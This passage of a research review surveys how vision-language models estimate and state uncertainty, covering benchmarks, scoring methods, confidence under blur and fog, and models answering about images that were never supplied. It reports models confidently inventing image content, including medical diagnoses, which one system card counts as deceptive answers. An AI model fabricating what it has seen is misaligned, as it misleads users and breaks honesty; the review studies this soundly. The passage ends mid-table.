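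They tested nine scores on Kosmos-2, LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GPT-4o-mini. Five are mean token entropy, sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and P(True). Another compares the answer's probability with and without the input, and the remaining three measure how similar ten sampled answers are to one another. They could compute only six of the nine for GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI doesn't release its full token probabilities. The table gives AUROC, which here is the chance that a random example from the subset gets a higher uncertainty score than a random clean one.

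| Model | Semantic entropy: image | Text | Cross-modal | Mean of all scores: image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

How well each score works depends more on the model than on the source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy was the best score on the text subset for three models, but sequence probability beat it on all three subsets for GPT-4o-mini. P(True) scored 0.27 on the image subset for Qwen-VL, so the model was usually more confident in its answers about poor photographs than about clean ones.

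In Wang and colleagues' detailed results, uncertainty is about equally hard to detect in the image and cross-modal subsets, at 0.62 each across the four models, and slightly easier in the text subset, at 0.65. These results don't support their conclusion that visual uncertainty is consistently the hardest kind to detect. They cite an average of 0.55 for LLaVA, but its nine image scores average 0.59, which is higher than its averages for text and cross-modal uncertainty.

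None of these results shows that a score can identify the source of the uncertainty. Qwen-VL's semantic entropy rises for poor photographs, bad questions and mismatches between the two, so a high value indicates a problem but not which one. Testing whether a score can distinguish the sources would require comparing the image subset directly with the text subset. The benchmark makes that possible, but Wang and colleagues compare each subset only with the clean one.

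### The weak response to blur

VLM-UQBench also includes clean examples that Wang and colleagues damaged on purpose, for instance by blurring the picture, adding typos to the question, or rewriting it to fit several objects. They use two measures to compare each example before and after the damage.

The Uncertainty Reflection Rate is the share of examples whose uncertainty score rises. If the score rises for seven of ten blurred photographs, the rate is 0.7. A score that moved at random would get about 0.5. The rates varied widely between models and datasets. Scores responded most reliably when the new question asked for an opinion, and least reliably to cross-modal changes.

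The Hallucination Consistency Coefficient measures whether the score rises more when the damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. It is a correlation:

HCC = (rise₁ − rise₀) / s × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

Here rise₁ is the average rise for the n₁ answers that became wrong, rise₀ is the average for the other n₀, n is the total number of answers, and s is the standard deviation of all the rises. Suppose blur makes four out of ten answers wrong. If the score rises by 0.6 on average for those four and by 0.2 for the other six, and s is 0.4, the coefficient is 1 × √0.24 = 0.49.

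Wang and colleagues ran this test on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where they knew every right answer. On questions about whether an object was present, blur turned a right answer into a wrong one in 26.0% of cases for LLaVA, 34.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 50.7% for Qwen-VL. Yet the coefficient for blur was low in all three models.

Scores with a low coefficient may still rise for every blurred picture, whether or not the answer changes. An app could then use them to detect blur, but not to decide which answers about blurred pictures to distrust. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each kind of damage by eye, so a different amount of blur might give a different result.

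The models are a larger limitation. All four have designs from 2023 and 2024 and were already old when the benchmark appeared. Unlike newer models, none reasons at length before answering.

### When the model reasons before it answers

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested newer models with and without written reasoning. They measured how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones, using the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how quickly the error rate falls as researchers discard the least confident answers first. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs of cat and dog breeds and on MathVista, a set of math questions about pictures. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

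| Task and score | No reasoning | Told to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds: mean token entropy | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| Breeds: P(True) | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| Breeds: agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| Mathematics: mean token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Mathematics: P(True) | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Mathematics: agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Token entropy loses most of its value because the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, so the final tokens mostly repeat a conclusion already in the text. In one example, a model reasoned its way to a length of 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence rose as it approached the wrong number.

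To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer and hid those mentions. They then recomputed the probability of the unchanged final answer. The rejection ratio for sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it reached without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

Welch and colleagues recommend agreement between samples as a score that stays reliable when models reason. With reasoning, its reliability improves a great deal on mathematics but falls by half or more on breeds, even though accuracy on breeds barely changes. The exception matters here because naming a breed is the closest of their tasks to naming a moth. One possible explanation is that samples about a breed may all start from the same mistaken view of the animal, while samples of mathematical reasoning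 can go wrong in different places.

### Why repeated answers can miss an ambiguous picture

Sampling varies the words in the model's answer, but the image tokens stay the same every time. If those tokens point strongly to one answer, the model will repeat it even when it is wrong. *Visual Semantic Entropy* gives the example of a picture of a bag that a model calls a "pouch" in every sample. The semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a correct answer that the model repeats every time.

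The paper tests this explanation on questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly. The researchers converted the final hidden state of each image token into a probability distribution over words, using the layer that normally produces the model's next token. They used the average entropy of these distributions to measure how definite the image representation was, then compared the 20% of examples with the lowest average entropy to the 20% with the highest. Every answer was wrong, so a good uncertainty score would be high in both groups. Semantic entropy was high only in the group with indefinite image representations.

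When the researchers added noise to the pictures in the definite group, the answers began to vary. For instance, the model called the bag a "pouch", a "bag" and a "pocket". Semantic entropy rose by 0.16 on average. It rose less with Gemma 3 and with a second dataset, and one of the four increases was not statistically significant. The questions came from VILP, a dataset whose wording suggests one answer while the picture shows another, so some of the errors may come from relying on the wording rather than from ambiguity in the picture.

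### Adding noise to the picture

The method that *Visual Semantic Entropy* proposes makes ten copies of the picture, adds slight random noise to each, and samples one answer per copy. It groups the answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group. The score is the average distance in meaning between two of these typical answers, drawn at random according to the size of their groups:

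u = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(k, j), summed over all ordered pairs of different groups

Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, and d(k, j) is the distance between the typical answers of groups k and j. Suppose six copies give "pouch", three give "bag" and one gives "pocket", and the distances are 0.5 between pouch and bag, 0.6 between pouch and pocket, and 0.8 between bag and pocket. The score is then 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.30. If all ten copies give "pouch", the score is still zero.

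The question stays the same. Earlier methods also rephrased it, but rephrasing moved the combined representation of picture and question more than four times as far as the noise did, so the answers varied mainly with the wording.

The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones. A-OKVQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and VLMs Are Biased contains pictures that can mislead a model into relying on memory.

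| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.746 | 0.798 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP | Gemma-3-4B | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma-3-4B | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Most of the gain comes from adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy, which raised its AUROC on A-OKVQA from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma-3-4B. The new way of measuring distance between groups added a further 0.022 and 0.003, respectively.

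It is less clear that the score measures visual ambiguity. In another test on A-OKVQA, the AUROC was 0.791 when the researchers added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 0.752 when they added noise everywhere except those objects. If the score depended only on whether the relevant object was ambiguous, background noise should have done little. Part of the gain probably comes from exposing answers that are unstable for any reason.

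The method therefore gives a better uncertainty score, but the score doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the picture or from gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that recognises the moth but guesses at its range could give a different region for each noisy copy, just as it could if the moth were hard to see. Subtracting the entropy without noise from the entropy with noise would help separate the two sources, because a large difference would suggest that the picture is the source. The paper uses this comparison to explain why sampling fails, but doesn't include it in the score.

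### Weighting tokens by their use of the image

Sampling ten answers is slow. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, keep the single answer and token entropy, but give more weight to tokens that depend on the picture. Their method, VIG-TUQ, measures this dependence in two ways. It compares the probabilities for each token with and without the picture, and it adds up the attention that the model gives to image tokens as it writes. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer takes in information from other tokens. Each measure is divided by its total over the answer, so that the shares add up to 1:

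VIG-TUQ = Σ (a × Jₜ + b × Aₜ) × Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy of token t, Jₜ is its share of the change when the picture is removed, Aₜ is its share of the attention to the picture, and a and b are adjustable weights. In the "North America" example, suppose the picture mostly affects "North", so that J is 0.9 for "North" and 0.1 for "America". With a = 1 and b = 0, the score is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.35 bits. The plain average is only 0.75 bits because it gives equal weight to "America", which has zero entropy.

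Hoche and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets. Average AUROC rose from 0.627 to 0.653 on OK-VQA (another set of questions that need outside knowledge), from 0.650 to 0.679 on VizWiz, and from 0.642 to 0.684 on questions about medical scans. On VizWiz and the scans, the method outperformed semantic entropy, and producing an answer with its score took 1.37 seconds on average, compared with 4.69 for semantic entropy. These results use weights tuned for each model and dataset. With one setting per model, the gain over token entropy was still between 0.011 and 0.039.

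Hoche and colleagues state that the measures of dependence on the picture are weights, not uncertainties. Dividing by the total removes the information that would be most useful for a source label, because the shares add up to 1 whether the picture strongly influenced the answer or hardly mattered. For a one-token answer, the weight is always a + b, so VIG-TUQ ranks such answers exactly as token entropy does. The undivided change in probability would at least show whether the model had used the picture, but not whether the picture was good enough.

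### Combining input ambiguity with varied answers

*FUSE* comes closer to separating the sources, because it computes one score from the input and another from the answers. The input score uses CLIP, an encoder that represents pictures and texts as points in a shared space. An added module replaces each point with a probability distribution, and a wider distribution counts as more ambiguity. For the answer score, the researchers sample 50 answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B and measure the volume that the answers' hidden states span, which is small when the answers have similar meanings.

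The method then combines the two scores by Bayes' rule, with the input score as the prior and the answer score as the evidence. The result is an average of the two scores, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If the prior is 0 with a variance of 1, and the evidence is 2 with a variance of 0.25, the combined value is (0 × 1 + 2 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.6. The table shows the AUROC for predicting errors on three datasets of questions about pictures.

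| Score | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| Variation in answers alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Combined | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |

The combined score is the best of the four, but the input score is well below chance. As reported, the model was usually right on inputs scored as more ambiguous and wrong on those scored as clearer. Reversing the input score would give 0.770 on OK-VQA, better than the combined score. Either the table reports the input score in the wrong direction, or the score measures something other than the ambiguity that makes questions hard.

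It is also unclear how the input score could improve the result. The model's hidden states contain 5,120 numbers each, and by the paper's formulas, 50 answers from a model of this size determine the evidence to within about 0.003. The prior would need to be almost as precise to have much effect, which seems unlikely because it is estimated without using the answers.

A system could show the two scores separately, but *FUSE* outputs only the combined one. Separate scores would be hard to interpret as labels for the source of the uncertainty, because blur can make answers vary as easily as a missing fact can. As with other methods based on sampling, the scores can also be low when the model is confidently wrong. Asked when the aircraft in a photograph was made, the model confidently answered 1940 for a Junkers Ju 52 from 1930, and the combined uncertainty was only 0.03.

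## Stated confidence when the image gets worse

A model's stated confidence would help users if it fell when a picture became too dark or blurred to answer from. Small models usually state about the same confidence as before. Some larger models lower theirs, though often by too little.

### Food photographs in bad light

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed 100 photographs of food to two open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, and asked which of four dishes each photograph showed. Both models have about 2 billion parameters. Ferdous then damaged the photographs in six ways (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking then enlarging), each at three levels of severity. Counting the originals, there were 19 conditions, and the two models gave 3,800 answers in total.

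Qwen2-VL-2B also had to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was between 87% and 90% in every condition. Ferdous compared this stated confidence with an internal confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The table shows the undamaged photographs and every condition with at least five wrong answers.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
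| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Moderate glare | 93% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate shrinking | 95% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Severe shrinking | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The figures for undamaged photographs rest on a single mistake, because the model got 99% of about 100 answers right. Six of the 19 conditions have one mistake, and two have none. The other rows of the table are better evidence, and they show the same gap. Except in severe low light, internal confidence scores between 0.85 and 0.97, while stated confidence is mostly a little better than guessing.

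For the severe low-light condition, Ferdous cut image brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but average stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and internal confidence by 5.7. Internal confidence also lost most of its ability to pick out errors. Its AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.75, which includes the chance value of 0.5. In the same condition, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its internal confidence fell only from 94% to 84%.

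The evidence on stated confidence comes from one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and one prompt. SmolVLM was left out because it produced a readable number in only one of 15 trial attempts. The prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85. Ferdous chose it because two others produced no readable confidence in five trials each, and acknowledges that it may partly explain why the stated confidence hardly changes. All the photographs show food, and the multiple-choice format did not allow the model to refuse.

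The size of the collapse is uncertain too. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up, retested Qwen2-VL-2B with the same kinds of damage. The model got 60% right in severe low light, compared with 22% in the earlier study. The follow-up accepts replies that give only the name of the dish, which the earlier study may have marked wrong. But about 99% of the model's replies in the follow-up included a readable confidence, so fewer than 30 of the 1,900 could have given only a name. The two results differ by 38 answers, so the change in scoring can explain only part of the difference.

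### Rescaling a number that hardly moves

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a model that is too confident or not confident enough. It changes every confidence p by the same formula, where T is the temperature:

p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

A temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. In the first study, Ferdous fitted the temperature to undamaged photographs, where Qwen2-VL-2B stated about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time. The best fit was 0.5, which turns 90% into 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 99%. ECE on undamaged photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

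In severe low light, the same temperature raised confidence from 87% to 98%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.650 to 0.756. ECE also rose in four other conditions, all with accuracy of 93% or less. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% improves calibration only if accuracy is closer to 99% than to 90%.

Fitting the temperature to dark photographs would lower the stated confidence, but an app would then need another way to identify the dark photographs, which the confidence was supposed to help it do. No temperature can improve the AUROC either, because the formula doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

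Stated confidence that barely varies can still look well calibrated, like the constant pattern in the example of ten insect photographs. In the follow-up, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while its internal confidence on the same answers had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95.

### Larger models

The follow-up also tested whether a larger model's stated confidence is more useful. Ferdous stored the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 so that it would fit on a small graphics card, and did the same with the smaller model for comparison. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

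| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal | Replies with a readable confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 | 99% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 100% |

Ferdous concludes that the gap between internal and stated confidence widens with model size, from 0.19 to 0.29, but this compares the two 4-bit models. At 16 bits, the small model has a gap of 0.39, so most of the larger model's advantage in internal confidence offsets what the small model lost through 4-bit storage. The results support the narrower conclusion that stated confidence was still a poor guide to errors at 7 billion parameters.

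The larger model's internal confidence did fall in low light. Ferdous set a threshold that let the model answer 90% of the undamaged photographs and kept it fixed. In severe low light, the model answered only 39% of the photographs and got all of those right. With the same procedure, the 4-bit small model gave wrong answers to 12% of all photographs in severe glare. MM-AQA, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline, also uses such thresholds as baselines.

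Internal confidence is sometimes less informative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal confidence stayed close to 0.999 on VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about photographs.

### Confidence in fog

Labels for image damage, such as "severe", mean different things in different studies. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, instead added artificial fog to 1,000 outdoor scenes and measured visibility in metres. Visibility is the distance at which a black object almost disappears into the fog. They estimated the depth of each scene so that the fog would fade distant objects more than near ones. The models had to identify an object in a red box by choosing one of four names.

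| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B: accuracy | Stated | Qwen3-VL-4B: accuracy | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 99% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 31 m | 92% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 16 m | 74% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| 8 m | 38% | 90% | 41% | 72% |
| 2 m | 25% | 90% | 31% | 61% |

Qwen3-VL-2B behaves much like Qwen2-VL-2B on dark images. The stated confidence of two other small models, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, also stayed at 90% or more. But Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell by 34 points, half as much as its accuracy, which fell by 68. Its internal confidence fell less, from 100% to 84%. In Qwen2-VL, internal confidence fell more than stated confidence, so researchers cannot assume that internal confidence responds better in every model. Fauzan and Surya ran Qwen3-VL-4B on only 400 of the scenes.

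Telling Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear did not lower its stated confidence. In the thickest fog, it stated 96%, compared with 90% under the ordinary instruction.

The type of question made more difference. When InternVL3.5-2B had to name the object, its stated confidence stayed at or above 90% at every level of fog. When the question was whether the object belonged to a particular category, its stated confidence fell from 94% to 40%, while its accuracy fell from 96% to 50%, the chance level for a yes-or-no question.

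Fauzan and Surya also checked the fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions with five severity levels. Even level 5 corresponds to a visibility of about 55 metres, and every model stayed within 5 points of its accuracy on clear images, so a test that stops there cannot show whether confidence falls when accuracy collapses.

### Refusals that improve the score

The same pattern appeared earlier in much larger commercial models. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with noise, blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear and stated 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the picture, it answered that there was nothing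 unusual on the sheep and again stated 95% confidence.

Confidence sometimes fell as the image got worse. Claude became less confident as a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, but it eventually placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy with at least 60% confidence.

The link between image damage and calibration was much clearer on 29 deliberately tricky questions than on 36 easy ones, where the models still got most answers right. On 13 counting questions, the models had to give a range they were 95% sure included the correct count. Usually, fewer than 25% of the ranges included it, with or without image damage, so the damage can't be the main cause of that overconfidence.

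Borszukovszki and colleagues also found that refusing to answer can improve calibration. GPT-4V refused more often than the other two models on blurred pictures and had the lowest ECE. But the study excluded refusals from both accuracy and ECE, so refusing can lower a model's ECE even if its stated confidence never changes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on ten questions and gets six right. Its ECE is 0.30. If it refuses three of the four questions it would get wrong, it is right on six of the remaining seven, or 86%, and its ECE falls to 0.04.

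Those three refusals help the user because they replace wrong answers, but they don't make the confidence on the remaining wrong answer any more accurate. The evidence that refusals cause the better scores is also limited, because on noisy pictures the three models refused at similar rates but had different calibration errors. The models were worse at recognising noise as damage than blur, and they sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting.

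### Flagging an unusable picture

A model can flag an image as unusable instead of giving a low confidence score. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical scans in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*. They took 200 brain MRI images, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays, and damaged them so badly that, in the researchers' judgment, diagnosis was impossible. On average, the models flagged poor quality in 19.4% of the MRI images, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the X-rays.

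Individual results differ widely from these averages. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI images with strong noise but none with strong rotation. Failing to flag a rotated scan is less clearly a mistake, since rotation leaves much of the anatomy visible. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, flagged 78% of a set of real eye photographs that specialists had marked as ungradable.

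The prompt also mattered. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of noisy MRI images when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to give a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A prompt that asks only for a diagnosis gives the model little opportunity to report that the scan is unreadable.

Fauzan and Surya saw a similar effect when they added an option to decline. At a visibility of 8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but a plain "I don't know" for only 53%. It stated 90% confidence in its answer when shown a uniform grey image, but chose the "too unclear" option 85% of the time when that was available.

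Adding the option isn't always enough. SmolVLM2 chose it for 96% of the clear pictures. On yes-or-no questions, the other models hardly ever chose it, and in the thickest fog they answered "no" almost every time.

### Confidence across tasks and model families

A question may be hard even when the image is undamaged. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied stated confidence on undamaged images and videos, with questions on mathematics, facts and college subjects. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, ECE was 0.496 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.321 for GPT-4.1, 0.245 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and 0.047 for o3, a later OpenAI model that uses images as part of its reasoning.

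o3 stated lower confidence on harder questions, so its low ECE is not simply the result of a constant confidence that happens to match its accuracy. On questions about videos, it was right 74.6% of the time on perception, with an ECE of 0.073, and 41.7% of the time on the harder adaptation questions, with an ECE of 0.092. Because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, o3's average stated confidence must have been at least 67% on perception and at most 51% on adaptation, a fall of at least 16 points. GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy on both, but if it was overconfident throughout, its ECE implies an average confidence of about 96% or 97% each time.

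Xuan and colleagues also presented the same problems as pictures and as text, for instance a function as a graph or as a formula. Most models were less well calibrated with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text, which suggests that it did not lower its confidence enough when the information was harder to extract. However, o3 was better calibrated with pictures, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.081 for text.

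With a two-stage prompt, the model first describes the picture and states its confidence in the description, then answers the question with that confidence in view. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the picture problems from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, which could account for about half of the improvement, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right. Developers can also train a model so that its confidence responds to image quality, but this requires access to the weights, which prompting doesn't.

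### Evidence on newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the strongest current models lower their stated confidence in individual answers as the image gets worse. Results from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters are a poor basis for predicting what the strongest models do, because even Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B differ considerably.

The closest evidence comes from *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), which tested 27 open models and six recent commercial ones. Kim and Moon showed each model three sample questions with pictures at one level of damage, then asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would get right. The model makes this forecast for the whole group of questions before answering any of them.

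Of the 25 open models analysed for blur, 24 predicted that their accuracy would fall, and 23 overestimated the fall, often predicting zero accuracy. Small models make the opposite error after answering, when their confidence barely changes. A model may therefore predict that blur will hurt its accuracy and still state high confidence in its answer about a blurred picture.

The commercial models forecast their own drops in accuracy better than the open models did. As a benchmark, Kim and Moon predicted each model's drop from the average drop of the other open models. Across blur, compression, noise and hidden areas, the open models' forecasts had an average error 15 points larger than the benchmark's. The error was 2 points larger than the benchmark's for GPT-6.1 Terra and 3 points larger for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both commercial models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these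 results may not hold for normal use.

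## Answering without using the image

A model's description of a moth's wings is useful only if the model got it from the photograph. Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the image. If a model would have given the same answer and description without the photograph, they aren't evidence about the moth, and its opinion of the photograph's quality is worthless too. The answer may still be right, because people mostly ask about common insects and a model that ignored every photograph could often guess the region. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the model used the photograph. Stated confidence can't show this either. In the fog tests by Fauzan and Surya, Qwen3-VL-2B stated 90% confidence about a uniform grey picture.

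### Questions about pictures that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about pictures without supplying them. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They sent each question, with no image and no other instructions, to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, the models answered as if they had seen a picture more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a number for a Texas licence plate and said there were 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

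Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. GPT-5 graded the replies and counted a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. A confident one-word answer therefore counts, even if it describes nothing.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models reported the missing picture more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. The line is false, so the resulting errors are not entirely the models' fault, but an app might send a similar line after an upload has failed.

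The researchers used a similar line in the prompt when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common.

### High scores without images

When Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six established benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The table gives the results for three of the models on MMMU-Pro, where each question has four options, and on MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images.

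| Model | MMMU-Pro, with images | Without | MicroVQA, with images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 63.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 68.8% | 32.1% |

The share of accuracy that models keep without the images overstates how much they can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its MMMU-Pro score. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from GPT-5.1's scores with and without images lowers the share to 45%. The images clearly helped, but the models answered far more questions correctly without them than they would have by random guessing.

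Researchers found that telling GPT-5.1 the image had been removed and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried this on. They suggest that a model behaving as if it has an image uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when it knows it is guessing. However, they did not examine the model's internal states, and a model that knows it is guessing may instead reason less carefully.

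A further experiment shows that a convincing description of an image doesn't prove that the model saw it. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays showed, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

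### Why OpenAI's results look different

OpenAI had already run a similar test, removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described these as confident answers about images that did not exist. The 9% is hard to reconcile with the high rates in *Mirage*, which also tested GPT-5.

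Training probably explains much of the difference between the CharXiv and Phantom-0 results. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for admitting when it could not complete a task, and the training tasks included questions about missing images. The CharXiv test closely resembles that training, while Phantom-0 covers many other kinds of picture. Asadi and colleagues also tested versions of the GPT models with reasoning turned off and used a different grading rule.

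OpenAI's next results suggest that the improvement was fragile. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports results of the missing-chart test for two newer models. It separates prompts with strict rules about answer format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
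| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of declining to answer. That accounts for only part of the increase, since GPT-5.2 still did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. The figures may also not be fully comparable with the earlier 9%, because the update describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, while the first card counted responses classified as deceptive.

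There is less public evidence about later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception on prompts typical of real use but gives no separate result for missing images. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, that term also covers claims to have tools that nobody provided, so Anthropic's statement does not show how often the model invents an image.

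### Looking for mirages in hidden states

A model may also ignore a picture it has been given, which is harder to detect because the answer looks the same whether or not the model used the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the hidden states of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model.

The researchers first ran each question with and without its picture. If the two answers matched and their wording was very similar, they labelled the answer given with the picture as mirage-like. If the model declined to answer without the picture, they labelled its answer with the picture as not mirage-like. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

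The labels are only a rough guide. A model might guess from the question that an X-ray shows no pneumonia, then look at the X-ray and correctly find none. Its two answers would match even though it used the X-ray for the second.

To keep the probes from simply learning which topics produce mirages, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model reword each question four times. When one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not, they paired the two answers, so that both concerned the same picture and nearly the same question. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on these pairs, and of a classifier given only the text of the answers. Chance accuracy is 50%.

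| Benchmark | Ovis: hidden states | Ovis: text | Qwen: hidden states | Qwen: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
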